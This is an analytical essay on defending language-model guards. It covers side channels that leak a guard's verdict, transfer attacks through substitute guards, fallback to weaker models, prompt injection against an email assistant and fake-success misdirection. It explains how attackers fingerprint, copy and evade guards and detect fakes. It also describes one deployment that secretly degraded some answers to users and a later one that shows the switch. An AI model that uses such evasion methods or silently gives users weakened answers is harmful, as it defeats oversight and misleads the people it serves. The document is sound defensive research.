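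A guard's running time can also reveal its verdict. *Time Will Tell* (2024) showed that an attacker could use response time and the lengths of the input and output to infer the results of a language model used as a yes-or-no classifier. The method works because a model takes longer to write more text. A guard could leak its verdict in the same way if it writes a long explanation when it flags something and a single word when it doesn't.

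McKenzie and colleagues doubt that an operator can hide the layers completely. They note that side channels often turn up in real systems, and a diagram in the 2026 conference version of *STACK* labels a fully hidden system "Probably unrealistic".

### The precedent of padding oracles

Cryptographers tried similar remedies to protect TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. Older versions of TLS often encrypted data in blocks of a fixed size. Before encrypting, the sender attached a code for detecting tampering and then added padding to fill the last block. A server could therefore reject an altered message because either the padding or the code was wrong. In *Attack of the week* (2013), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that an attacker who could tell these errors apart could use the server as a *padding oracle*, decrypting a captured message by sending altered copies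 to the server and observing its responses.

The designers of TLS learned of this in 2002 and removed the error messages that distinguished the two failures. Researchers then found that they could tell the failures apart by timing the server, because it rejected bad padding immediately without checking the code. The specification for TLS 1.2, *RFC 5246* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008), requires servers to return the same error and take essentially the same time in both cases. It recommends computing the code even when the padding is wrong. This left a small timing difference, since the computation takes slightly longer for longer data, but Dierks and Rescorla wrote that nobody believed it was large enough to exploit.

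In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson's Lucky 13 attack exploited timing differences of less than a microsecond, which they could detect over a local network with several thousand queries. Distinguishable errors also reappeared. *curious padding oracle in openssl cve* (2016) describes a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that sent a different alert for one kind of malformed message.

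The remaining leak in TLS resembles the one in the table of response times. In both, the system keeps working after an error to hide where it occurred, but the amount of work still depends on the input. The differences in response time between a guard and a language model are likely to be far larger than a microsecond, although language models' response times also vary much more. The comparison is limited because an attacker learns something exact about a fixed secret from a padding error, while a guard's verdict on one wording is only a rough indication of how it will treat the next.

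The remedies had some value. Green writes that the designers were basically right about the small timing difference for several years, as far as anyone knew. But he recommended newer encryption methods that avoid the problem altogether. An email assistant's operator has no equivalent method for separating instructions from data.

### Practising on a substitute

An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked a request still knows when an attack works, because they receive the confidential report. They can also practise on another system. *CorrectGuard* (2026), a study of how to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct, used three guards with public weights (Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard) as stand-ins for commercial guards. An attacker can do the same, with full access to the guards' scores and no limit on queries, and the target's operator won't see any of it.

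If the target uses a public guard, the attacker can practise on an exact copy, and keeping the choice of guard secret may not prevent this. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a test that uses an AI agent's responses to identify which guard protects the agent. In several scenarios, it identified four open-source guards without a mistake.

The substitute doesn't have to be identical to the target's guard. In FAR.AI's transfer attack, the practice guards ran on a model from Alibaba and the target's guards ran on one from Google. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) used open models to generate prompts that also got past two versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's moderation services.

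Attackers who can't find a suitable substitute may be able to train one. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes a method that collects a system's inputs and outputs and uses them to train a copy of its guard. The researchers applied it to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Uniform refusals might make the copy less accurate, because the attacker couldn't tell which refusals came from the guard.

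McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise operators to control access to their guards and to any closely related models, including those offered as open weights or through moderation services. They expect a guard to resist transferred attacks better if its developer trains it on private data or starts from a model that nobody else has. A large AI company can do this, but a small business that buys its guard from Microsoft, Google or Amazon can't, because the attacker can buy the same product. Following the advice would also hinder research, because FAR.AI built its test system from public models, and outsiders would have fewer chances to find flaws in guards if fewer were public.

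A prompt injection attacker who practises on a purchased guard learns only whether the email is likely to pass the guard, not whether the assistant's model will obey it.

### Fewer queries for the operator to notice

The transfer attack was developed elsewhere and then sent the target 40 queries for each harmful request. McKenzie and colleagues note that this makes it less likely to attract attention than the attack that learned from the target directly. The published settings suggest that a single run of the direct attack against the input guard took about 262,000 queries, if it tested 16 candidate texts on 16 requests at each of its 1,024 steps. The guard would have flagged many of them, giving plenty of warning to an operator who watches accounts for repeated flags.

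Hiding which layer blocked a request makes it harder for attackers to search for a working injection directly on the operator's system, which gives them more reason to practise on a substitute. This doesn't make the attack any easier, because they could have used a substitute from the start. But the operator may no longer see attackers who would otherwise have developed their methods on an account it could observe.

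The figure of 40 queries also leaves out the tests used to select the candidate texts. If an attacker tried 100 pairs on ten requests each, the tests would add 1,000 queries. The operator would still see far fewer queries than in a direct search, but more than the published number implies.

### Whether to rely on secrecy

The advice to hide verdicts and restrict access to guards seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, from the 1883 work on military cryptography that Nasr and colleagues cite. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs become public through former employees, published papers and patient testing, and the owner may not find out. A compromised design is also harder to replace than a compromised key. Secrecy also keeps independent researchers from finding weaknesses before criminals do.

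The opposing view is that guards can't meet this standard, so an operator who insisted on it would have no guard at all. Nobody has shown how to build one that reliably withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it. Secrecy at least forces attackers to spend time and money finding out what they would otherwise know, and some will give up.

Developers often disclose part of a design. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) withholds the exact prompt of a guard used in a commercial product, citing security risks and proprietary details. It does include the method, details of the model, and specifications that other researchers could use to build a comparable classifier. These let others check the work, but they also help attackers, who need a comparable classifier to develop a transfer attack.

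An attacker who lacks a guard's private weights can't compute its verdicts, but a similar guard can be a very useful substitute. Private weights can therefore protect less than a secret key, since a key that is almost right is normally useless. FAR.AI's transfer attack worked a third of the time even with guards that weren't closely related.

Hiding verdicts is easier to reconcile with Kerckhoffs's principle than hiding designs. *RFC 5246* publicly specifies that servers return the same error for two different failures, and attackers can read it too. An operator could likewise announce that all its layers produce identical refusals after identical delays without helping an attacker tell which layer blocked a request.

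McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which layer refused a request, but they also want operators to test layered systems against adversaries who understand how the layers are structured. An operator can do both by giving its testers full information about the layers and telling its users very little. If an assistant can forward confidential files safely only while no attacker knows which guard it uses, the operator should require the user's approval before the assistant forwards them.

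## Answering flagged requests with a weaker model

An operator can use *fallback*, which means having a less capable model answer a flagged request instead of refusing it. This still helps honest users while giving malicious ones less than they hoped for. If the operator doesn't mention the switch, the user gets a weaker answer that looks like a normal one, which is called *silent degradation*. OpenAI and Anthropic both used fallback for new models in the first half of 2026, and both faced complaints about weaker answers given without notice.

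### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that was its first rated High for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers detect signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that field. OpenAI expected this rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic.

In a Hacker News post of 12 February, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber wrote that Codex had worked normally in the morning but became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the responses came from a version of GPT-5.2.

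OpenAI seems not to have told users about the switch at first because it introduced rerouting before the notices were ready, not because it had a policy of secrecy. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user relayed a statement that OpenAI planned to add notices to every version of Codex. *Cyber Safety* describes a later stage, when a test version of the command-line tool showed the notices and other versions were to follow within days. By then OpenAI was also telling users that they could find the responding model's name in their request logs.

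Some reports blamed the rerouting on a bug that had misclassified harmless accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cyber Safety* that its classifiers may flag legitimate security work and even work unrelated to security, but it doesn't mention a bug, so it is unclear how much of the rerouting a bug caused. A bug could explain why harmless accounts lost the newer model, but not the missing notices, which OpenAI was still adding.

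OpenAI made these decisions mainly by account, not by request. People who lost GPT-5.3-Codex could get it back by verifying their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber, and companies could apply for a whole team. Verification may not always have helped, since a later comment on Hacker News reported that the rerouting had returned on a verified account. Like OpenAI's suspensions of API access, rerouting whole accounts gives an attacker little to learn from, but an honest programmer who once asked something that resembled hacking gets a weaker model for all their other work too. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

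### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with extra classifiers. In its launch post, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or suspected *distillation*, the use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened, and its early data showed fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same arrangement.

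The model's system card, a 319-page safety document, described a fourth safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as help with training infrastructure or AI chip design. Willison (2026), a blogger on language models, quoted the original wording, under which this safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make Fable 5 less effective. It could alter the prompt, apply steering vectors (which push the model's internal computations in a chosen direction), or use fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

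The cyber, biology and distillation fallbacks to a weaker model were visible to users from the start. Only requests about frontier AI development could be handled without telling the user, and Fable 5 answered those itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that the system would silently switch to a less capable model. The original system card rules this out, and Goldman's report is consistent with the card.

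Anthropic announced on 10 June that it would make the fourth safeguard visible too, and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". The revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, confirms that these requests now fall back to an Opus model. It is not known how many people received a weakened answer before the change, because the 0.03% figure was a forecast and the people affected had no way to tell.

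| Deployment | What Anthropic or OpenAI flagged | What answered | What the user saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, at first | Suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 | No notice, but the model's name in detailed logs |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, later | Suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 | A notice, starting with the command-line tool |
| Fable 5 | Cyber, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 | A notice |
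| Fable 5, at launch | Frontier AI development | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Nothing |
| Fable 5, after the change | Frontier AI development | Opus 4.8 | A notice |

### What a hidden switch denies an attacker

An attacker who sees a notice that a weaker model has taken over learns that the guard flagged the request, just as they would from a refusal. They can then reword the request until the notice stops appearing. If the switch is hidden, a poor answer might mean that the guard flagged the request or that the task was too hard for the model. Unlike a fabricated success, the answer may also contain some real help, which makes it harder for the attacker to dismiss as a defensive response.

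Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the fourth safeguard. The company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time, while invisible ones can be targeted more narrowly. If attackers can see which requests the guard flags, the operator has to flag a wide range of requests around the forbidden subject so that small rewordings don't get through, and some of those requests will be harmless. When attackers can't see what gets flagged, the operator can keep the guard closer to the requests that matter.

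The system card's test results allow a rough estimate of how much a hidden switch could slow an attacker down. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable 5 solved 30.2% of tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 14.5%. A single failure says little about which model was responsible, because both usually fail. If *p* and *q* are the two success rates, the number of independent tasks needed to tell the models apart, with a 5% risk of error in either direction, is about

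[1.645 × (√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + √(*q*(1 − *q*))) ÷ (*p* − *q*)]².

This comes to about 72 tasks. The same formula gives about 480 tasks for Terminal-Bench 2.1, an easier benchmark on which Mythos 5 scored 88% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search, used 660,000 queries against Anthropic's earlier guard. At 72 tasks per verdict, a search of that size would need more than 47 million graded tasks.

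### How the switch leaks

The estimate assumes that the attacker can judge only whether answers are right, but the Codex subscriber needed only one log entry to identify the model. An operator can remove the model's name from logs, but honest developers use that information to find faults.

Speed is a second clue, because different models run at different speeds, but it is less reliable than a model name. One user on OpenAI's forum found GPT-5.3-Codex itself about three times slower than its predecessor on launch day, and suspected heavy load. Fallback can also add a delay. In Anthropic's server-side version, the wait for the first part of a streamed answer includes the time the first model took to decline.

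An attacker may notice the switch sooner from an answer's style than from its correctness, since every answer contains many choices of wording and layout. The Hacker News comment about the verified account called the difference between the two models "apparent" and quick to notice. An attacker can check for the switch more systematically by comparing a suspect answer with answers to similar harmless requests, or with one from another account.

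Anthropic's original safeguard would probably have been harder to detect than OpenAI's switch. It used no second model that could appear in a log, and steering or a changed prompt need not affect speed much. But it was aimed at people who build language models, many of whom measure model quality for a living. They also knew what to look for, because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard. Anthropic withdrew it before anyone could learn how well it would have stayed hidden.

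Visible fallback can limit feedback in a different way. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic's API sends later turns straight to the weaker model. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for attempts that would fail again, but those turns also carry no new verdict. An attacker has to start a new conversation for each test, which is a small obstacle for a program, and may have to pay for some of the refusals.

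### What it costs honest users

The Codex subscriber knew how to turn on detailed logs and read them. Someone who didn't might have concluded that the model had gotten worse or that their own instructions were at fault. With Anthropic's hidden safeguard, even an expert would have found nothing in the logs. A user who trusts a deliberately weakened answer may deploy faulty code or abandon an approach that would have worked.

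Silent degradation can also invalidate research. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, but in 20.9% of the trials Opus 4.8 finished the task after a safety refusal. Anthropic could report that share because the switches were visible. If they had been hidden, an outside researcher would have published 84.3% as a measurement of Fable 5 alone. Fallback can also affect users unevenly, since it occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions overall but in more than a fifth of these trials.

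The problem would have been worse in AI research, the field the hidden safeguard covered. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to implement two training methods and the safeguard weakens only one implementation. The researcher would see that method fail and might reject it, with no reason to suspect the tool. Anthropic targeted a narrow set of tasks, so this might have been rare, but nobody outside the company could have known which results the safeguard had affected.

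A business may also need a record of which model did a piece of work, for instance because it has tested and approved only one. With Anthropic's visible fallback, the API response names the model that answered, marks where one model took over from another, and lists every attempt. These details matter most in a streamed answer, where Opus can continue from text that Fable has already written, so that a single document comes from two models. To hide the switch, an operator would have to omit these details from the customer's copy or falsify them.

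The remedies for a mistaken switch to a weaker model all depend on users knowing about the switch. OpenAI asks Codex users to report mistaken rerouting with a feedback command. Anthropic has verification programmes for security professionals and for life scientists, and asks users to report requests that it wrongly blocked. Anthropic said that its invisible safeguard produced "very few false positives", but users couldn't have contradicted this.

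Users may also doubt answers that a safeguard hasn't affected. After reading the system card, anyone who used Fable 5 for AI development had reason to wonder whether a safeguard had caused each disappointing answer, although Anthropic expected almost no answers to be affected. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objecting to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

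Some of the criticism was of the restriction itself, which a notice doesn't address. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### The case for fallback and for hiding it

The case for visible fallback is strong where harmful and harmless requests look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A guard can't easily distinguish such work from an attempt to make a poison. With fallback, a user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer from the weaker model, which Anthropic considers "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The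 operator can therefore flag more requests.

Anthropic used this freedom at launch, when it blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but estimated that waiting for a better classifier would delay the model by weeks or months for everyone. In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. In its tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, though professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them.

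Anthropic hid the fourth safeguard partly because it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous models without equivalent protections. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the people willing to break those terms have the most reason to search for a way around a visible guard. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic also wanted to protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

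Making the safeguard visible had a downside for honest users. Anthropic warned that they might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, so some people whom a narrow hidden safeguard would not have affected may now get a weaker model. But they know when it happens, and they can complain or take the task to another company's model. Secrecy was also of doubtful benefit against well-funded AI developers, who could have run the 72 tasks, or the 480, to check whether they were getting degraded answers on an important line of work.

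Anthropic has kept fallback visible since then. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do next. Opus 5.5, a later model, has a similar safeguard for frontier AI development and visibly falls back to Opus 5.

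Fallback prevents misuse only if the weaker model can't do the harm in question, so Anthropic chooses the substitute by subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 for some hacking requests. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the reasoning of Opus 5 and 5.5 instead of sending them to another model.

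### A weaker model reading a malicious email

The main reason for using a weaker model does not apply to prompt injection. A less capable model gives less help with a difficult task such as designing a biological weapon, but any model that can run an email assistant can easily forward a confidential report. An attacker who plants an instruction in an email needs the assistant to have access to the inbox and to do what the email says. A weaker model has the same access and may be more likely to follow the instruction.

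The system card for Fable 5 includes tests of this willingness. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the model that underlies Fable 5. Attackers had up to 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in web browsing. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning. The safeguards here are Anthropic's extra protections against injection at launch, not the classifiers that trigger fallback.

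| Setting | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Mythos 5, safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.45% | 7.03% | 0.41% | 2.09% |
| Computer use | 0.82% | 7.14% | 0.46% | 5.11% |
| Web browsing | 29.7% | 31.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |

Without safeguards, injections worked about 16 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5 in coding, and about nine times as often in computer use. In browsing, the two models were about equally vulnerable without safeguards, but Opus 4.8 did much better with the safeguards of the time. Updated safeguards then reduced the browsing rates to zero for Mythos 5 and 0.08% for Opus 4.8. A weaker model is therefore not always easier to hijack, but an operator can't treat it as a safe substitute without testing it in the same setting. Some of these results come from few scenarios, with only 14 for computer use.

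Fallback can accidentally expose a weaker model to an injection. Anthropic's checks cover everything that Fable 5 reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. Anthropic then reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. For example, an email might contain both code for breaking into computers and an instruction to forward a confidential report. The classifier flags the code, and Opus 4.8 takes over. Opus 4.8 is less able to turn the code into a working attack, but it reads the same instruction and may be more likely to follow it.

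An attacker might include such material on purpose so that the weaker model reads the email. The apps stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so the attacker's email could also lower the quality of the user's later, unrelated work.

Hiding the switch to the weaker model makes this worse. The sender of a malicious email doesn't see the assistant's answers, so a silently weakened answer misleads only the recipient, who also loses a warning that something in the inbox was suspicious. Hiding the switch would deny some feedback to an attacker practising on a test account, but they could still see whether the assistant forwarded the test file, which is what they most want to know.

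An injection guard should therefore keep flagged text away from any model that can act on it. If the user asks for a summary of ten emails and the guard flags one, capability fallback gives all ten to a weaker model. Removing the flagged email instead lets the stronger model summarise the other nine. Google's Gemini may similarly answer from only part of a user's material. If the user needs to know what the flagged email says, the operator can have it summarised separately by a model that cannot read the rest of the inbox or send anything.

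## Giving attackers false signs of success

An operator using *misdirection* answers a flagged request with harmless output designed to look like the result of a successful attack. If this works, the attacker stops searching too early or keeps refining a text that never got past the guard. Fallback instead gives a flagged user a weaker answer that may still be of some use.

Misdirection is aimed at the judge, the language model that scores the target's answers in an automated attack. The judge easily detects a refusal, so the attack program tries again. If the judge scores a fake answer as real, the program may report success and stop, or it may build new prompts from the useless one.

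Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that refusals guide attackers towards prompts that work. They looked at attacks in which PAIR, a program that rewrites a prompt after each failure, eventually got past an input filter. Of these attacks, 12% had succeeded by the first step, 36% by the third, and all by the fifth. The final figure means little because the sample excluded attacks that never succeeded. The cumulative rate would have risen even if PAIR had learned nothing from the refusals.

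### How fakes bury the real successes

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of them truly succeed. The judge recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the failures. By Bayes' theorem, the share of accepted attempts that are real is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × *f*).

If the guard refuses flagged requests, *f* might be 1%. The table shows what happens if misdirection raises it to 50%.

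| | Refusals | Misdirection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real successes the judge accepts | 90 | 90 |
| Failures the judge accepts | 99 | 4,950 |
| Share of accepted attempts that are real | 48% | 1.8% |
| Average attempts until the judge accepts one | 53 | 2 |
| Average checks needed to find a real success | 2.1 | 56 |

A program that stops at the first accepted attempt ends up with a real jailbreak about half the time when the guard uses refusals, but less than one time in 50 when it uses misdirection. Misdirection doesn't help the guard catch any more attacks, so the 90 real successes remain, and an attacker who can tell them from the fakes loses nothing.

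Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, a June paper from the network-testing company Keysight, developed a general version of this calculation. If the guard refuses and sometimes misses an attack, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows. If the guard misdirects and the attacker can check only *K* accepted attempts, the chance stays below a limit of

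1 − (1 − *v*)ᴷ,

where *v* is the share of accepted attempts that are real. This is the formula for repeated attempts, with checks in place of attempts. In the example, five checks find at least one real success 96% of the time with refusals and 9% of the time with misdirection. The limit applies to one round of a search, so an attacker who runs several rounds and checks *K* attempts in each can exceed it.

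### Writing a convincing fake

ProAct, Zhao and colleagues' system from October 2025, steps in when the protected model refuses a request or a separate guard flags one. A language model then writes a fake answer, and a second model checks whether it looks harmful and relevant. If it doesn't, the first model tries again, up to a limit. The first model receives only a short summary of the request, which makes it less likely to produce something truly harmful. Many of the fake answers are meaningless strings of emoji or computer code presented as the requested instructions in encoded form.

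Soosahabi and Namsani's fake answers are ordinary prose. Each one opens cooperatively, expands the shuffled words of the request into about 200 words of harmless text, and ends with a question. Six judges accepted between 43% and 98% of these answers on average. The researchers also tried telling a model without safety training to write misleading answers. Some of its answers were harmful, so an operator who generates fakes carelessly could help the attacker.

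*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system meant to keep attackers talking in conversations that start innocently and gradually turn harmful. It uses four language-model agents: one delays and answers vaguely, another gives elaborate replies that suggest progress, a third records the attacker's tactics, and a fourth coordinates the others. Together they add 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to each exchange, which Li and colleagues count as a benefit because it slows the attacker down.

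### Results when attackers trusted the fakes

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four attack programs and four sets of harmful requests. The attacks' average success rate fell by between 11 and 61 percentage points, depending on the model. In the best case, the success rate fell from 94% to zero. In one of the worst, the X-Teaming program still succeeded 69% of the time against a small Llama model, down from 79%.

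They also added ProAct to three existing defences on GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives success rates averaged over the four sets of requests. DAGR searches for a single prompt that works, while X-Teaming attacks over a whole conversation.

| Existing defence | DAGR | DAGR, with ProAct | X-Teaming | X-Teaming, with ProAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 35% | 91% | 30% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 33% | 24% | 80% | 20% |
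| Input filter | 55% | 20% | 66% | 30% |
| Output filter | 46% | 37% | 15% | 1% |

Adding ProAct improved every defence, but fake successes weren't always better than refusals. Against X-Teaming, the output filter alone let through half as many attacks as ProAct alone. Zhao and colleagues took their success rates from the attack programs' own reports. A program that accepts a fake success would report it as a real one, and the paper doesn't explain how they removed these cases.

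Soosahabi and Namsani checked which successes were real. They used the same model and the same guard, Meta's Llama Guard 3, throughout, and changed only whether the guard returned a refusal or a fake response. Each attack program attempted 50 harmful requests. The results below are for Vicuna, an older open model.

| Attack program | Real successes, refusals | Real successes, fakes | Claimed successes, refusals | Claimed successes, fakes |
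| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 5 | 0 | 8 | 43 |
| GPTFuzz | 10 | 0 | 23 | 48 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

GPTFuzz stopped after an average of about seven rounds when given fakes, compared with 38 when given refusals. AutoDAN-Turbo rarely classified a fake as a success and used nearly all its rounds, but found no successful attacks. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that the fakes distorted the scores AutoDAN-Turbo uses to choose its next strategy. On a second model without safety training, only one of the 150 attacks succeeded with fakes.

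HoneyTrap's results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues ran 100 attack conversations against four models and compared HoneyTrap with four defences that add safety instructions to the prompt. Attacks succeeded in 6% to 14% of conversations with HoneyTrap, and in 11% to 26% with the best alternative for each model. But when people rated a sample of the answers, the attack success rate was 6% with HoneyTrap and 5% with a simple safety reminder. With a different language model as the judge, the rates were 7% and 2%.

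HoneyTrap gave a misleading answer in 53% to 67% of conversations, about twice the rate of the best alternative. Li and colleagues took the attacks from a prepared set and counted a conversation as misleading if a judge gave at least one answer a particular score, so these rates don't measure how often attackers were deceived. They found that HoneyTrap made attackers use more tokens, but a real attacker could leave the conversation.

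### Attackers who expect fakes

Nasr and colleagues want defenses tested against adaptive attackers. Such attackers could prompt the judge to look for fakes, use several judges, or keep searching after an apparent success.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a stronger judge would reject ProAct's fakes. GPT-5 gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance, only slightly less than the 4.8 from GPT-4.1-mini. But nobody had told GPT-5 that the answers might be fake. An attacker could also easily instruct a judge to reject encoded answers or decode them first.

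Li and colleagues describe one of their tests of HoneyTrap as adaptive, but it used prepared prompts that compressed a whole conversation into a single message. These attacks succeeded between 2% and 17% of the time. The test changed the style of attack but didn't include an attacker who knew how HoneyTrap worked.

Only Soosahabi and Namsani tested an attacker who expected fakes. They told PAIR's judge that the target might return cooperative but useless answers, and required a prompt to pass at least two of three repeats. PAIR then achieved two real successes in 50 when the target gave fake answers and five when it refused, a difference that could easily be chance. With fakes, 35 of PAIR's 37 claimed successes were false, so a warning alone didn't solve the attacker's problem. However, PAIR still stopped at the first answer that passed its test.

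Combining judges helped the attacker more. Soosahabi and Namsani estimated the effect of accepting an answer only if enough of their six judges scored it highly. The last two columns give the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success if the guard misses 5% of harmful answers.

| Rule | Fakes accepted | Real successes rejected | Limit with one check | Limit with five checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
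| Three judges score above 0.7 | 71% | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| Four judges score above 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 35% | 88% |

Soosahabi and Namsani present this as a trade-off, because a stricter rule discards more real successes. But the attacker gains far more than they lose, since the stricter rule cuts accepted fakes by almost nine-tenths and keeps 82% of the real successes. The estimate used harmful answers that were easy to recognise, so an attacker would probably lose more real successes in practice.

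An attacker could also train a judge to recognise the fakes by sending requests that the guard is certain to flag and collecting the replies. Once the judge is reliable, a fake reveals the guard's verdict just as a refusal does. The operator would have to keep changing the style of the fakes, and none of the three studies tested how long one style would keep deceiving attackers.

Research on honeypots, decoy computer systems that attract hackers, suggests that this kind of knowledge matters. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the AI hacking agent in *Rouxii* (2026) identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19% when it didn't. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), which tested decoys against hacking agents, says that an attacker who cross-checks the secrets they find could weaken its defence. It also says that its results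 don't show that deflecting an attacker works better than blocking one.

### The cost of checking

An attacker can recover the hidden signal with any check that fake successes fail. The simplest is to have a person read the accepted answers. In the Bayes example, if each answer takes five minutes to read, finding a real success would take about ten minutes with refusals and four hours and 40 minutes with misdirection. The extra time is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants thousands of jailbreaks, but not for one who needs only a single jailbreak.

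A second automated check costs much less, and it removes most of the fakes if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. Suppose it also recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 1% of fakes. Of the 5,040 answers that the first judge accepted, it would pass 81 real ones and about 50 fakes, so 62% of those left would be real. The attacker pays for 5,040 extra judgments and loses nine real successes. If the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, the attacker still pays for those judgments but learns almost nothing from them.

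How easily the attacker can check an answer depends on what they asked for. If they asked for a computer program, they can run it. Assessing instructions for making a dangerous substance may take an expert, who may still be unsure without a laboratory. Misdirection is therefore most promising when it is easy to write a plausible answer that the attacker would struggle to check.

### Injections with results the attacker can see

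Most prompt injections fall at the easy end of this range. On a test account, a program can check the receiving mailbox after every attempt, at almost no cost, to see whether the assistant forwarded the report. In the Bayes example, an attacker with such a check would find all 100 real successes, including the ten the judge would miss. Soosahabi and Namsani explicitly exclude such cases from their model and assume that checking is slow, costly or limited.

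To fake this result, the operator would have to send something to the attacker's address. This would fail on a test account, because the attacker wrote the "confidential" report and can compare it with what arrives. It might work against an outsider who has never seen the real report. But the operator would have to invent a believable document and send it to a criminal in the customer's name. The attacker would also learn from the message that an assistant had probably read the email and might be worth attacking again.

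A web request is easier to fake. If an injection tells the assistant to open an address on the attacker's server, the operator could open it from an isolated machine, and the attacker would see a visit that looks like success. The attacker can guard against this by requiring the request to include information only the assistant can access, such as a phrase from another email in the test inbox.

Some injections have results that are hard to check. Soosahabi and Namsani point to MUZZLE, a program that uses a judge to refine injections against web-browsing agents. If the attacker wants an agent to describe a product more favourably, the judge has to decide whether the description has changed enough, and a fake answer might mislead the judge. But this matters only if the attacker can see the agent's answer, so it would happen mainly on a test account.

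Operators can also place decoys among the assistant's tools. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes fake tools that do nothing and have no legitimate use, so any call to one signals an indirect injection. For example, the email assistant could have a decoy function for exporting the whole inbox. If an injected instruction triggers it, no data leaves and the operator gets a warning.

The paper claims that these warnings have 100% precision, because no harmless request leads to the decoy. That seems optimistic, since a language model can choose the wrong tool, and a user might want to export an inbox. The decoy also doesn't stop an injection that uses the real function for sending email. An attacker who checks the receiving mailbox will find it empty, so the decoy is more useful for detecting the attack than for faking its success.

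### False answers to honest users

Guards also flag harmless requests, and misdirection then gives an honest user a false answer. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attacks, and the guard catches 95 of them but also flags 0.05% of the harmless requests. It would flag about 500 harmless requests, so 84% of the false answers would go to honest users.

Refusals would affect the same people but do less harm. If a guard blocks a nurse's question about an overdose, the nurse knows to look elsewhere, but if it returns a fluent answer designed to pass as genuine, the nurse may rely on it.

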